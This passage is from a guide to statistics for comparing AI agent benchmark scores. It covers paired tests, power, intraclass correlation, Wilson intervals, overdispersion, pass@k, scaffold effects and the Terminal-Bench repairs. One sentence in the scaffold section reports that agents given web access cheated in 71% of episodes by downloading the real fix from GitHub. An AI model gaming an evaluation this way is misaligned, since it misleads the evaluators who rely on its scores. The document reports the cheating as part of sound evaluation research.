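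In Wang's SWE-bench Verified example, the two models came from training runs that started from the same saved model. The task part of the standard error was about a sixth of the answer part. With one answer per task, the difference between the models was 1.7 standard errors, short of the 1.96 needed for significance at the 5% level. Averaging over five consecutive saved versions of each model raised the difference to 3.5 standard errors. The variance formula gives almost the same improvement, a factor of about 2.1.

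The gain is smaller on HumanEval, which has 164 short programming problems. The table gives Wang's figures for two models that each solve about half of the problems.

| Method | Standard error of the difference (points) | Difference needed for p < 0.05 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer | 6 | 12 |
| Unpaired, averaged answers | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, one answer | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, averaged answers | 1–2 | 2–4 |

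Getting below 4 points requires both pairing, which reduces the noise from differences in problem difficulty, and averaging, which reduces the noise from randomness in the answers.

There are exceptions. On CRUXEval, a test of code reasoning, most of the noise came from variation between repeated answers at a temperature of 0.8 and from the choice of questions at 0.2, although the total stayed about the same. The evidence is also more limited for agents than for models answering single questions. Public SWE-bench results usually contain one attempt per task, so they show the total noise but not how much comes from each source. Two training runs with a common starting point are also unusually similar to each other.

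The total noise can be predicted from the share of tasks the agents solve, $p$, and the number of tasks, $n$. For one attempt per task, Wang found that the paired standard error of a difference is about $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, the same as the standard error of one agent's score. For two agents that each solve about half of 500 tasks, this is 2.2 points, so a difference needs to exceed about 4.4 points to be significant.

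Wang explains this with a model in which two agents have the same success rates, and those rates follow a U-shaped distribution with many tasks near 0 or 1. In the model, an agent's total variance is $p(1-p)$, and exactly half of it is within tasks. DeepSWE-preview comes very close to that split.

### How many runs a comparison needs

Before testing two agents, the evaluator can calculate how many runs it would take to detect a difference of a given size. Suppose each agent's score has a standard deviation of $s$ between runs. After $T$ runs of each agent, the difference between their averages has a standard error of $s\sqrt{2/T}$.

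A difference is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. Random error can push the measured difference below the true one, so the true difference $\Delta$ must be larger than that for the test to detect it reliably. A normally distributed estimate falls more than 0.84 standard errors below its true value 20% of the time. For an 80% chance of detection, called 80% *power*, $\Delta$ must therefore be at least $1.96+0.84$ standard errors, which gives

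$$T = 2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\left(\frac{s}{\Delta}\right)^2.$$

Bjarnason and colleagues observed a median standard deviation of 1.5 points. With that standard deviation, detecting a 2-point difference takes 9 runs per agent, and a 1-point difference takes 36. On SWE-bench Verified, 36 runs are 18,000 episodes per agent. Raising the power from 80% to 95% increases the number of runs needed to detect a 2-point difference from 9 to 15.

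The number of runs needed is sensitive to $s$. With the smallest standard deviation in the same experiments (0.7 points), detecting a 1-point difference would take 8 runs, and with the largest (1.8 points) it would take 51. An evaluator who estimates $s$ from a short pilot should allow for considerable error in the planned number of runs.

This calculation covers only the fixed list of tasks, because $s$ measures variation between runs of the same tasks. To say that one agent is better on tasks of this kind in general, the evaluator also has to include $\omega^2$. The table shows the true difference, in points, that a test on 500 tasks would detect with 80% power when $s$ is 1.5. The last two columns assume that, for a single run, the task part of the standard error is a sixth or a half of the part from repeated attempts. The ratio of a sixth comes from Wang's pair of training runs and the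 ratio of a half from MATH500, so the last column only illustrates what might happen with less similar agents.

| Runs per agent | These 500 tasks | Wider population, ratio 1/6 | Wider population, ratio 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.9 | 6.0 | 6.6 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 4.2 |
| 9 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 3.6 |
| 36 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |

For similar agents, such as two versions of one agent, nine runs are nearly as informative about new tasks as about the old ones. If the agents differ more in which tasks are hard for them, going from 9 runs to 36 barely helps, and more tasks are needed. Miller calculates that with an $\omega^2$ of 1/9, detecting a 3-point difference takes about 969 tasks even with no within-task variance, and suggests that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000.

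### What intraclass correlation adds

Mustahsan and colleagues recommend reporting the intraclass correlation alongside an agent's accuracy as a measure of consistency. It is the share of total variance that comes from differences between tasks. They call 0.75 or more good and less than 0.5 poor. They ran each of 165 GAIA questions and 50 FRAMES questions 64 times. FRAMES tests finding and combining information from several documents. The last column of the table is calculated from their other figures.

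| Questions | Agent (with web search) | Accuracy | Intraclass correlation | Between-task variance | Within-task variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA Level 1 | GPT-4o | 22.7% | 0.561 | 0.100 | 0.08 |
| GAIA Level 1 | GPT-5 | 62.3% | 0.774 | 0.185 | 0.05 |
| GAIA Level 2 | GPT-4o | 23.2% | 0.662 | 0.119 | 0.06 |
| GAIA Level 2 | GPT-5 | 54.2% | 0.745 | 0.187 | 0.06 |
| GAIA Level 3 | GPT-4o | 6.6% | 0.304 | 0.019 | 0.04 |
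| GAIA Level 3 | GPT-5 | 44.2% | 0.629 | 0.160 | 0.09 |
| FRAMES | GPT-4o | 63.5% | 0.735 | 0.174 | 0.06 |
| FRAMES | GPT-5 | 77.3% | 0.496 | 0.088 | 0.09 |

On GAIA Level 3, GPT-5's results change more from run to run than GPT-4o's, with about twice the within-task variance. The researchers conclude that GPT-5 is more consistent because its intraclass correlation is twice GPT-4o's, but GPT-4o's correlation is low mainly because its accuracy is very low. On FRAMES, GPT-5 has both the lower correlation and the larger within-task variance, so it is less consistent by either measure. Within-task variance is the more direct measure of consistency.

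Whether an improvement in accuracy is real depends on its size relative to its standard error. The researchers advise trusting an improvement only if the intraclass correlation improves too, but this condition is unnecessary. GPT-5's lead on Level 3 is more than four standard errors even without pairing, and it would be just as convincing if the correlation had fallen.

Estimating the correlation from a few runs requires a correction for noise. The variance of the task averages includes leftover noise of $\sigma_w^2/T$, which makes tasks look more different than they are. Wang subtracts this noise, but Mustahsan and colleagues do not. Their estimate for GPT-4o on Level 3 falls from 0.382 with four runs to 0.341 with eight and 0.304 with 64. They attribute the fall to regression to the mean and recommend at least 32 runs for complex tasks. If the missing correction were the only cause, calculating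 back from the 64-run value would give about 0.40 with four runs and 0.35 with eight, so it probably explains most of the fall.

Their paper also gives the pooled standard error, $\sqrt{\hat\mu(1-\hat\mu)/(nT)}$, where $\hat\mu$ is the overall accuracy. This formula wrongly counts repeats as new tasks. For GPT-4o on the 53 Level 1 questions, it would give a 95% margin of ±1.4 points. The margin in the paper's table is ±8.7 points, which closely matches a calculation from the 53 question averages. The published intervals therefore seem sound, but a reader who used the formula would get an interval about six times too narrow.

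### Few tasks, or scores near zero

The usual 95% interval, the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, relies on the *central limit theorem* (CLT), which says that the average of many independent results is approximately normally distributed. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested these intervals on simulated benchmarks with known success rates. With 100 tasks, the intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, which is a modest error. The formula fails badly, however, when an agent solves almost none or almost all of the tasks.

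*SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on long office workflows in real business software. The best model solved four of the full set of 106 tasks (3.8%), and two models solved none. For those two, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, as if they were certain to fail every future task.

The *Wilson interval* avoids this. With $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, its limits are

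$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}.$$

| Tasks solved | Usual interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 106 | 0.1% to 7.4% | 1.5% to 9.3% |
| 0 of 106 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 3.5% |

Bowyer and colleagues recommend either this or a Bayesian interval. For $k$ successes in $n$ tasks, the Bayesian interval comes from a beta distribution with parameters $1+k$ and $1+n-k$. Both methods assume one result per task, so entering every repeated run as a separate task would reproduce the pooling error. Their more elaborate Bayesian model gives each group of related questions its own success rate, and it could treat the repeats of a task as one group.

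A better interval can't make up for missing information. Even four solved tasks against none is not a significant difference, because if two agents are equally good, there is a one-in-eight chance that one or the other wins all four tasks on which they differ. Partial credit helps by adding information. Shi and colleagues also score the intermediate results in each workflow, and on that measure Claude Opus 4.7, which solved four tasks, leads Gemini 3.1 Pro, which solved none, by 43.9% to 27.1%.

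### When results vary more than the model predicts

If an agent has a chance $p$ of solving a task, the binomial model gives the number of successes in $m$ independent runs a variance of $mp(1-p)$. *Overdispersion* means that real counts vary more than this model predicts. Buran and Čadek, in *Benchmarks as Random Variables* (2026), found strong signs of overdispersion on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and on Toolathlon, a benchmark for agents that use tools.

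They began with a Rasch model of ability and difficulty, then let the chance of success vary around its prediction according to a beta distribution. If $\kappa$ measures how tightly the chances cluster around the prediction, the variance of the count becomes

$$mp(1-p)\left(1+\frac{m-1}{\kappa+1}\right).$$

With five runs and a $\kappa$ of 4, for example, the variance is 1.8 times the binomial value. The extended model fitted both benchmarks much better. The ranking of agents hardly changed, but standard methods had substantially underestimated the uncertainty. *HoF-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI systems can rediscover known software vulnerabilities, reports the same pattern in repeated passes.

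The consequences depend on the cause. An agent may be better at a few tasks than its general level would suggest, perhaps because its training covered those software projects. The Rasch model doesn't account for this, but an evaluator who calculates a separate success rate for each task already has.

A disturbance that affects many episodes at once is more serious. If a search service fails for an hour, it affects all the tasks running at that time, and the run contains less information than it would if its episodes were independent. To check for this, the evaluator can compare the standard deviation of the run scores with $\sqrt{\sigma_w^2/n}$, the value that independent episodes would give. If the observed value is clearly larger, shared disturbances are probably affecting the runs, and spreading the runs over different days would give a more accurate estimate of the noise.

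### One success in five, or five out of five

Repeated runs also make it possible to report more than an average. The measure *pass@k* is the share of tasks an agent solves at least once in $k$ attempts, and *pass^k* is the share it solves every time. If the agent solved task $i$ in $c_i$ of $m$ runs, the estimates are

$$\text{pass@}k = \frac1n\sum_i\left[1-\frac{\binom{m-c_i}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}}\right], \qquad \text{pass}^k = \frac1n\sum_i\frac{\binom{c_i}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}}.$$

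These formulas average over every possible set of $k$ runs from the $m$ available. A task with four successes in ten runs contributes 0.976 to pass@5, since only 6 of the 252 possible sets of five runs contain no success, but it contributes 0 to pass^5, since no set of five contains only successes.

Bjarnason and colleagues report a pass@5 of 52.9%, an average score of 34.4% and a pass^5 of 15.5% for DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym. In five attempts, the agent would succeed every time on 15.5% of tasks, fail every time on 47.1%, and get mixed results on the remaining 37.4%. If every task had a 34.4% chance of success, pass@5 would be 88% and pass^5 only 0.5%, so the tasks differ a great deal in difficulty.

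The researchers describe pass@5 and pass^5 as optimistic and pessimistic bounds, but these are not error bars around 34.4%. Pass@5 is relevant when something, such as a proof checker, can recognize a correct attempt. If an agent has to handle the same kind of customer request correctly every time, pass^5 is the relevant measure.

The choice of measure can change which agent ranks higher. In an example from Wang, one model has a 10% chance of success on every question, while another always solves half of the questions and never solves the rest. The second model has the higher average, 50% against 10%. But with enough attempts and a reliable checker, the first model can solve every question, while the second still solves only half.

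Pass@k also needs its own error bars. Qiu widened conventional intervals to account for shared templates. This worked well for the average score, but the 95% intervals for pass@16 contained the true value as little as 76% of the time.

### A paired test of two agents

Suppose a team wants to know whether a new scaffold, agent B, is better than its current one, agent A. It decides in advance to run each agent five times on the same 200 unrelated tasks, with the same model, temperature and caps. These are the results of the first run.

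| | B solves the task | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A solves the task | 76 | 20 |
| A fails | 34 | 70 |

Agent A scores 48% and agent B scores 55%. If the team treated the two scores as unrelated, the 7-point difference would have a standard error of 5.0 points. The paired calculation instead gives each task a value of +1 if only B solved it (34 tasks), −1 if only A solved it (20 tasks), and 0 otherwise. The variance of these values is $54/200 - 0.07^2 = 0.265$, so the standard error is $\sqrt{0.265/200}$, or 3.6 points.

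*McNemar's test*, which Mustahsan and colleagues recommend for paired results, uses only the 54 tasks on which the agents differ:

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|34-20|-1)^2}{34+20} = 3.13.$$

The p-value is 0.08, so one run isn't enough to establish a difference. If the team added runs one at a time and stopped as soon as the p-value fell below 0.05, it would too often find a difference that isn't real. The team avoids this by completing the five runs it had planned.

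With five runs, the team subtracts A's success rate from B's on each task. If B solved a task four times and A solved it twice, the difference is 0.4. Suppose the 200 differences have a mean of 0.060 and a standard deviation of 0.305. The standard error is $0.305/\sqrt{200} = 0.0216$, so B leads by 6.0 points, with a 95% interval of 1.8 to 10.2 and a p-value of about 0.005. Entering all 1,000 pairs of episodes into McNemar's test would be another pooling error.

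This interval applies to the wider population of similar tasks. For the 200 tasks themselves, the team needs only the within-task variances. If the two agents' variances add up to 0.215, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.215/(5 \times 200)}$, or 1.5 points, and the interval narrows to between 3.1 and 8.9.

The new scaffold is very probably better, but the team still has to decide whether it is worth adopting, because with enough runs even a tiny consistent advantage becomes statistically significant. If agent B costs twice as much to run, a gain of 10 points might justify the expense, but a gain of 2 might not. The wider interval includes both.

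## Judging whether two published scores can be compared

In the comparisons so far, one evaluator controlled the tasks and settings for both agents. A reader of published scores usually has only two reports, written by different people for different purposes, and has to work out from them what the difference in scores means.

A difference between two published scores may show very little. GPT-6 Astra has at least three published scores on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Vals AI reports 87.27% with Terminus 2, the benchmark's baseline scaffold, Snorkel AI reports 87.4% with OpenAI's Codex CLI, and Artificial Analysis reports 89.9% at a setting labeled "High". The largest gap, 2.6 points, is less than three of the 89 tasks. Wang's rule gives a standard error of about 3.5 points for a difference between single runs, so chance could explain the gap, but so could the scaffold or the setting.

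### Seven checks, in order

The order matters because a standard error means little if the two agents took different tests.

| Check | What released data can correct | What needs a rerun |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Task version and subset | Rescore both agents on the unchanged tasks they share, using per-task results | Changed tasks, tools or resources |
| 2. Scaffold | Nothing, unless someone has published both models in one scaffold | Any other mismatch |
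| 3. Model version and provider | Nothing | Any mismatch, if the old version still exists |
| 4. Limits and sampling settings | Apply the lower step cap to both sets of trajectories, if the agents didn't know their budget | A higher limit or a different temperature |
| 5. Treatment of failures | Recount both scores under one rule, using each episode's outcome and stop reason | Episodes whose outcome nobody recorded |
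| 6. Number of runs | Replace a best run with the average of all runs | Too few runs to settle the question |
| 7. Uncertainty | Calculate a paired standard error from per-task results | An interval too wide to be useful |

Many published comparisons fail at the first two checks. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) examined 57 reports that seven companies issued with their flagship models. Only a third of the agent results in a report used the same benchmark, version, subset and scaffold as those for the company's previous flagship model.

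A missing subset of tasks is often easy to handle. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently, notes in *Why benchmarking is hard* (2025) that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks for its o3 and o4-mini models because of infrastructure problems. A model that solved 334 of the 477 would score 70.0%. On all 500 it would score between 66.8% and 71.4%, depending on how many of the other 23 it solved. If a rival's per-task results are public, a reader can rescore the rival on the same 477.

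The third check includes the provider because the same open-weight model can behave differently on different services. In Epoch AI's tests, some providers cut responses off below the limit they advertised. Amazon Bedrock did not receive the reasoning-effort setting that OpenRouter was supposed to pass on, so one model performed the same at all three effort levels.

Treating failures differently can change a score by as much as the gaps that companies announce. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, drop episodes lost to infrastructure faults. One of their agents solved 19 of the 43 remaining tasks, or 44.2%. Counting the two lost tasks as failures would lower its score to 42.2%.

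### How much the scaffold changes a score

Epoch AI calls the scaffold the biggest influence on overall performance. On SWE-bench Verified, switching scaffolds changed the score by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. Epoch AI considers the effect of the execution environment moderate, and usually small unless the environment is broken or lets agents cheat. In early runs where Liu and Han gave agents web access, agents using DeepSeek and Qwen models cheated in 71% of episodes by downloading the real fix from GitHub. Liu and Han discarded those runs and blocked the network.

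Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that on long tasks the scaffold often matters more than the choice among similarly capable models. They ran three models in three increasingly sophisticated scaffolds, twice each, on 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks.

| Model | Minimal scaffold | Improved scaffold | Full scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
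| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

The variance between scaffolds was 7.8 times the variance between models. That ratio depends heavily on the design, because the researchers chose models close together on a leaderboard and a minimal scaffold without retries or error recovery. They also count six ranking reversals in nine comparisons. Six is the most that three models and three scaffolds can produce, but scaffolds that ranked the models at random would still produce six reversals 47% of the time. The gain from the minimal to the full scaffold is convincing, but the reversals are not, because no two models in the same scaffold differ by more than 5 points and the standard error of such a difference is about 3.5.

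Liu and Han ran seven models in three scaffolds that people use in practice: Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model only a command line. They also repeated many of the runs unchanged. On 45 hard SWE-bench Verified tasks, switching scaffolds changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, the same share as rerunning the same agent, while switching models changed 26%. On 445 other tasks, they ruled out a difference of more than 5 points in eight of twelve comparisons between scaffolds.

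The repeated runs also show how a false scaffold effect can arise. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the three scaffolds scored within 0.2 points of one another in the first run. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a statistically significant gap within that run. Over both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

Scores differ greatly between some pairings of model and scaffold. In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra on 63 Terminal-Bench 4 tasks. Claude led by 7.9 points in a scaffold called OpenHands and trailed by 30.2 in one called PI. With 63 tasks, the first gap could be chance, but the second gap and the 38-point swing between them could not.

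*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) fitted one average effect for each model and each scaffold across many benchmarks, and the range of model effects was 5.2 times as wide as the range of scaffold effects. But a scaffold that helps one model and hurts another can have an average effect near zero, so a reader can't correct for a scaffold mismatch by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

Some apparent scaffold effects are caused by limits on the run. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, found that GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in Codex than in Terminus 2 under Terminal-Bench 2.1's normal time limits. This was mainly because Terminus 2 was slower, and most of the gap disappeared when they allowed 32 times as long.

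### The same settings for every model, or the best for each

If every model runs in the same scaffold with the same limits, differences between scores come from the models and from noise. This setup also lets outsiders repeat the test and keeps a developer from gaining by trying more configurations than its rivals and reporting the luckiest result. Epoch AI warns that customizing the scaffold for each model risks tuning the scaffold to the test, and suggests comparing models in a standard scaffold such as mini-SWE-agent.

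One argument for model-specific settings is that a shared scaffold can favor some models over others. PI's command line has no default timeout, so a command that hangs can use up the rest of an episode. Li and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra sets its own timeouts on most commands in PI. A leaderboard that used only PI would favor models that do this, even though a user could get the same protection from another scaffold. Companies also choose a scaffold to suit their model when they deploy an agent, and Epoch AI accepts that measuring the best a model can do requires using leading products such as Claude Code.

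Running each model in its developer's own scaffold doesn't ensure that the scores are comparable, because that scaffold may not be the model's best. In Li and colleagues' tests, Claude Code was Claude's best scaffold on two of three benchmarks, but Codex was not GPT-6 Astra's best on any of them.

In *Harness-Bench*, Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026) measured how much sharing one scaffold lowers models' scores. They ran ten models in seven scaffolds, picked the best scaffold for each model on some of the tasks, and tested those choices on the rest. Using the chosen scaffolds instead of one shared scaffold raised the share of tasks completed in full by 2.5 to 2.7 points, but changed the average score, which includes partial credit, by at most 0.14. At least by average score, most of the apparent fit between model and scaffold did not carry over to new tasks.

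A shared scaffold is the better default for comparing models, provided the claim names the scaffold. Running both models in a second scaffold makes the claim much stronger, and two models in two scaffolds is the smallest version of the grid that Zhang and colleagues recommend. If the ranking reverses between scaffolds by more than noise, the result is about agents (models combined with scaffolds) and can't be credited to the models alone. Scores with tuned settings help show what a model can do, and they are fair to compare if each developer had the same number of tries and chose its settings on other tasks, as Yao and colleagues did.

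### What the repair of Terminal-Bench 2.0 changed

Two scores can also mislead because the benchmark is faulty. Buchanan and colleagues audited all 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0 and found defects in 28, although the tasks had passed human review and withstood attempts to cheat before release. Some tasks had more than one defect. In 57% of the faulty tasks, the tests did not match the instructions. One test, for example, passed only if the agent left a database file byte-for-byte identical, which was not stated in the instructions. In 43%, something outside the benchmark had changed, such as a software package or a website. In 29%, the environment or its resource limits interfered with valid solutions.

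The researchers then ran 19 agents on both the original and the repaired version, 2.1. Scores rose by up to 12 points. Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 gained the most and climbed three places, while the two weakest agents scored slightly lower. Most of the repaired tasks were hard, so the defects had mainly lowered the scores of strong agents. Five tasks whose pass rates rose from 15% or less to over 50% accounted for about 63% of the total change on the repaired tasks.

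The ranking was much more stable. Its Spearman correlation between the versions, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.958, with a 95% interval of 0.881 to 0.979. If $d_i$ is the number of places agent $i$ moved and $n$ is the number of agents, then without ties

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

For 19 agents, a correlation of 0.958 means the squared changes in rank add up to about 48, so a typical agent moved 1.6 places. Some of that movement may be noise, since a second run of version 2.0 would also have reordered agents with similar scores.

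Stable ranks support broad conclusions, such as that an agent far above another on version 2.0 is probably still better. They don't validate the scores themselves, the size of the gaps, or the order of agents a place or two apart. They also don't make scores comparable across versions, because repairs alone can make a new model tested on 2.1 look up to 12 points better than an old one tested on 2.0. The average relationship between the versions can't reliably correct a particular agent's score, since Claude Code with Opus 4.6 scored over 7 points above the level it predicts. The two versions also share 61 unchanged tasks, so any defect the audit missed in them would affect both rankings.

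Small changes in score can also reorder neighboring agents on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. Dong and colleagues corrected the scores using results from strengthened tests, which rejected 17.7% of the median agent's accepted solutions. The correction reversed 8 of 18 neighboring pairs, but so did deleting the same share of successes at random. Neighbors were typically 0.2 to 0.4 points apart, so their order was mostly noise even before the correction.

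Readers with per-task results can look for tasks that a frontier model failed in every one of many attempts. Anthropic advises that such tasks are usually broken. According to Terminal-Bench, no task in version 2.1 remained unsolved after the repairs.

### Rerun, regrade or reuse

Since version 4.0, Terminal-Bench has used its version numbers to show what happens to old scores.

| Part of the number that changes | Typical change | What to do with old results |
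|---|---|---|
| First (4.0.0 to 5.0.0) | Tasks, prompts, tools or resources | Rerun the agent |
| Second (4.0.0 to 4.1.0) | Tests or other graders | Regrade the saved results |
| Third (4.0.0 to 4.0.1) | Documentation, or fixing the version of an outside package | Reuse the scores |

Old runs can be regraded after a benchmark changes only if the change could not have affected the agent's behavior. A corrected test that runs after the agent finishes meets this condition, but a new time limit does not, because it can change what the agent does. Regrading also requires a saved copy of the final files or environment. Pinning a package's version does not correct scores from runs made after the package had changed.

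Version 4.0 got a new first number because it removed 8 tasks, fixed 19 and changed the resources. This numbering rule doesn't apply to earlier versions. Version 2.1 changed instructions and resources as well as tests, so agents tested on 2.0 need to be rerun even though the first number stayed the same.

### What benchmark papers disclose

All these checks need information that authors often leave out. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) began the audit reported in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* after failing to work out why two reports on SWE-bench Verified differed by about ten points for nominally the same model. They scored eight papers introducing agent benchmarks and four introducing older question-and-answer or programming tests. Each paper received 0, 0.5 or 1 for its disclosure of the benchmark's identity, the scaffold, the model settings, the cost and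 the kinds of failure.

The eight agent papers averaged 0.38 and the older ones 0.66. None of the eight reported the cost of running the models or identified the exact software environment by a *digest*, a code that changes whenever the contents do, whereas a name such as "latest" can refer to different software a year later. AgentBench scored highest of the eight, at 0.70, partly because it counted failures by type. SWE-bench and GAIA each scored 0.20.

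The scaffold category, which didn't apply to the older papers, raised the agent average slightly, although Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest that it lowered it. Without that category, the average would be 0.36. The gap comes from the categories that both groups share.

This is a small pilot in which one person scored each paper once. A high score does not mean an experiment was sound. The pilot covers the papers that introduced the benchmarks, not the later announcements where most readers see benchmark scores. Its most useful product may be a template that evaluation software can fill in automatically.

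### A completed record

The record below describes an invented evaluation of an invented model, Heron-2. It contains most of the information in Moghadasi and Ghaderi's template and adds the failure rule, the standard errors and how the evaluator chose the settings.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | ClerkBench 3.1.0, all 500 tasks, with the grader from the same release |
| Scaffold | Loom 1.4.2, default prompt; command line and file editor |
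| Environment | Container digest on file; 4 processors, 8 GB guaranteed, 24 GB kill limit; no internet |
| Model | Heron-2, September 2026 version, on the developer's own service; runs on October 5–9, 2026 |
| Sampling | Temperature 1.0, top-p 0.95, as the developer recommends; no seed available |
| Limits | 100 model responses per episode, 32,000 output tokens per response, 2 hours |
| Choice of settings | Limits from a pilot on 50 other tasks; no other scaffold tried |
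| Runs | 5 per task, 2,500 episodes |
| Outcomes | 1,525 solved; 910 failed; 40 reached the step cap, 15 the output cap and 10 the time limit |
| Failure rule | Unfinished episodes count as failures; evaluator reran 12 after a provider outage, under a rule written beforehand |
| Score | 61.0%, the average of all five runs |
| Standard error | 0.7 points for these tasks, 1.7 for the wider population |
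| Cost | 2.0 billion input tokens, 50 million output tokens, $2,100 |
| Released data | Every trajectory, and the result of every task in every run |

### A 3-point lead

Suppose a rival model, Plover-3, has a published score of 58.0% on ClerkBench. Whether Heron-2's 3-point lead is meaningful depends on what Plover-3's evaluator disclosed.

If both scores have equally full records, with the same tasks, scaffold and settings and five runs per task, a reader can test the lead by subtracting the two success rates on each task. If the 500 differences have a standard deviation of 0.265, the standard error is $0.265/\sqrt{500}$, or 1.2 points, and the 95% interval for the lead is 0.7 to 5.3 points. This supports the claim that Heron-2 is better than Plover-3 in Loom on tasks of this kind, but it doesn't show whether the lead would hold in another scaffold.

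If the settings match but the evaluator ran Plover-3 only once and released no per-task results, the reader can't do a paired calculation. Plover-3's score has a standard error of 2.2 points and Heron-2's has one of 1.7, so the difference has a standard error of 2.8. The lead is then barely more than one standard error and fails the last check. More runs of Plover-3, with per-task results, could still settle the question.

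Now suppose the record is complete but shows an output cap of 4,096 tokens, which ended 200 of Plover-3's 2,500 episodes. With a higher cap, Plover-3 could have scored from 58% to 66%. The lead fails the fourth check, no matter how small its standard error is. Only rerunning Plover-3 with the 32,000-token cap would make the scores comparable.

If the announcement gives only "58% on ClerkBench", the claimed lead fails the first check, because the reader can't tell which version of the benchmark Plover-3 was tested on or how many of the tasks it attempted.
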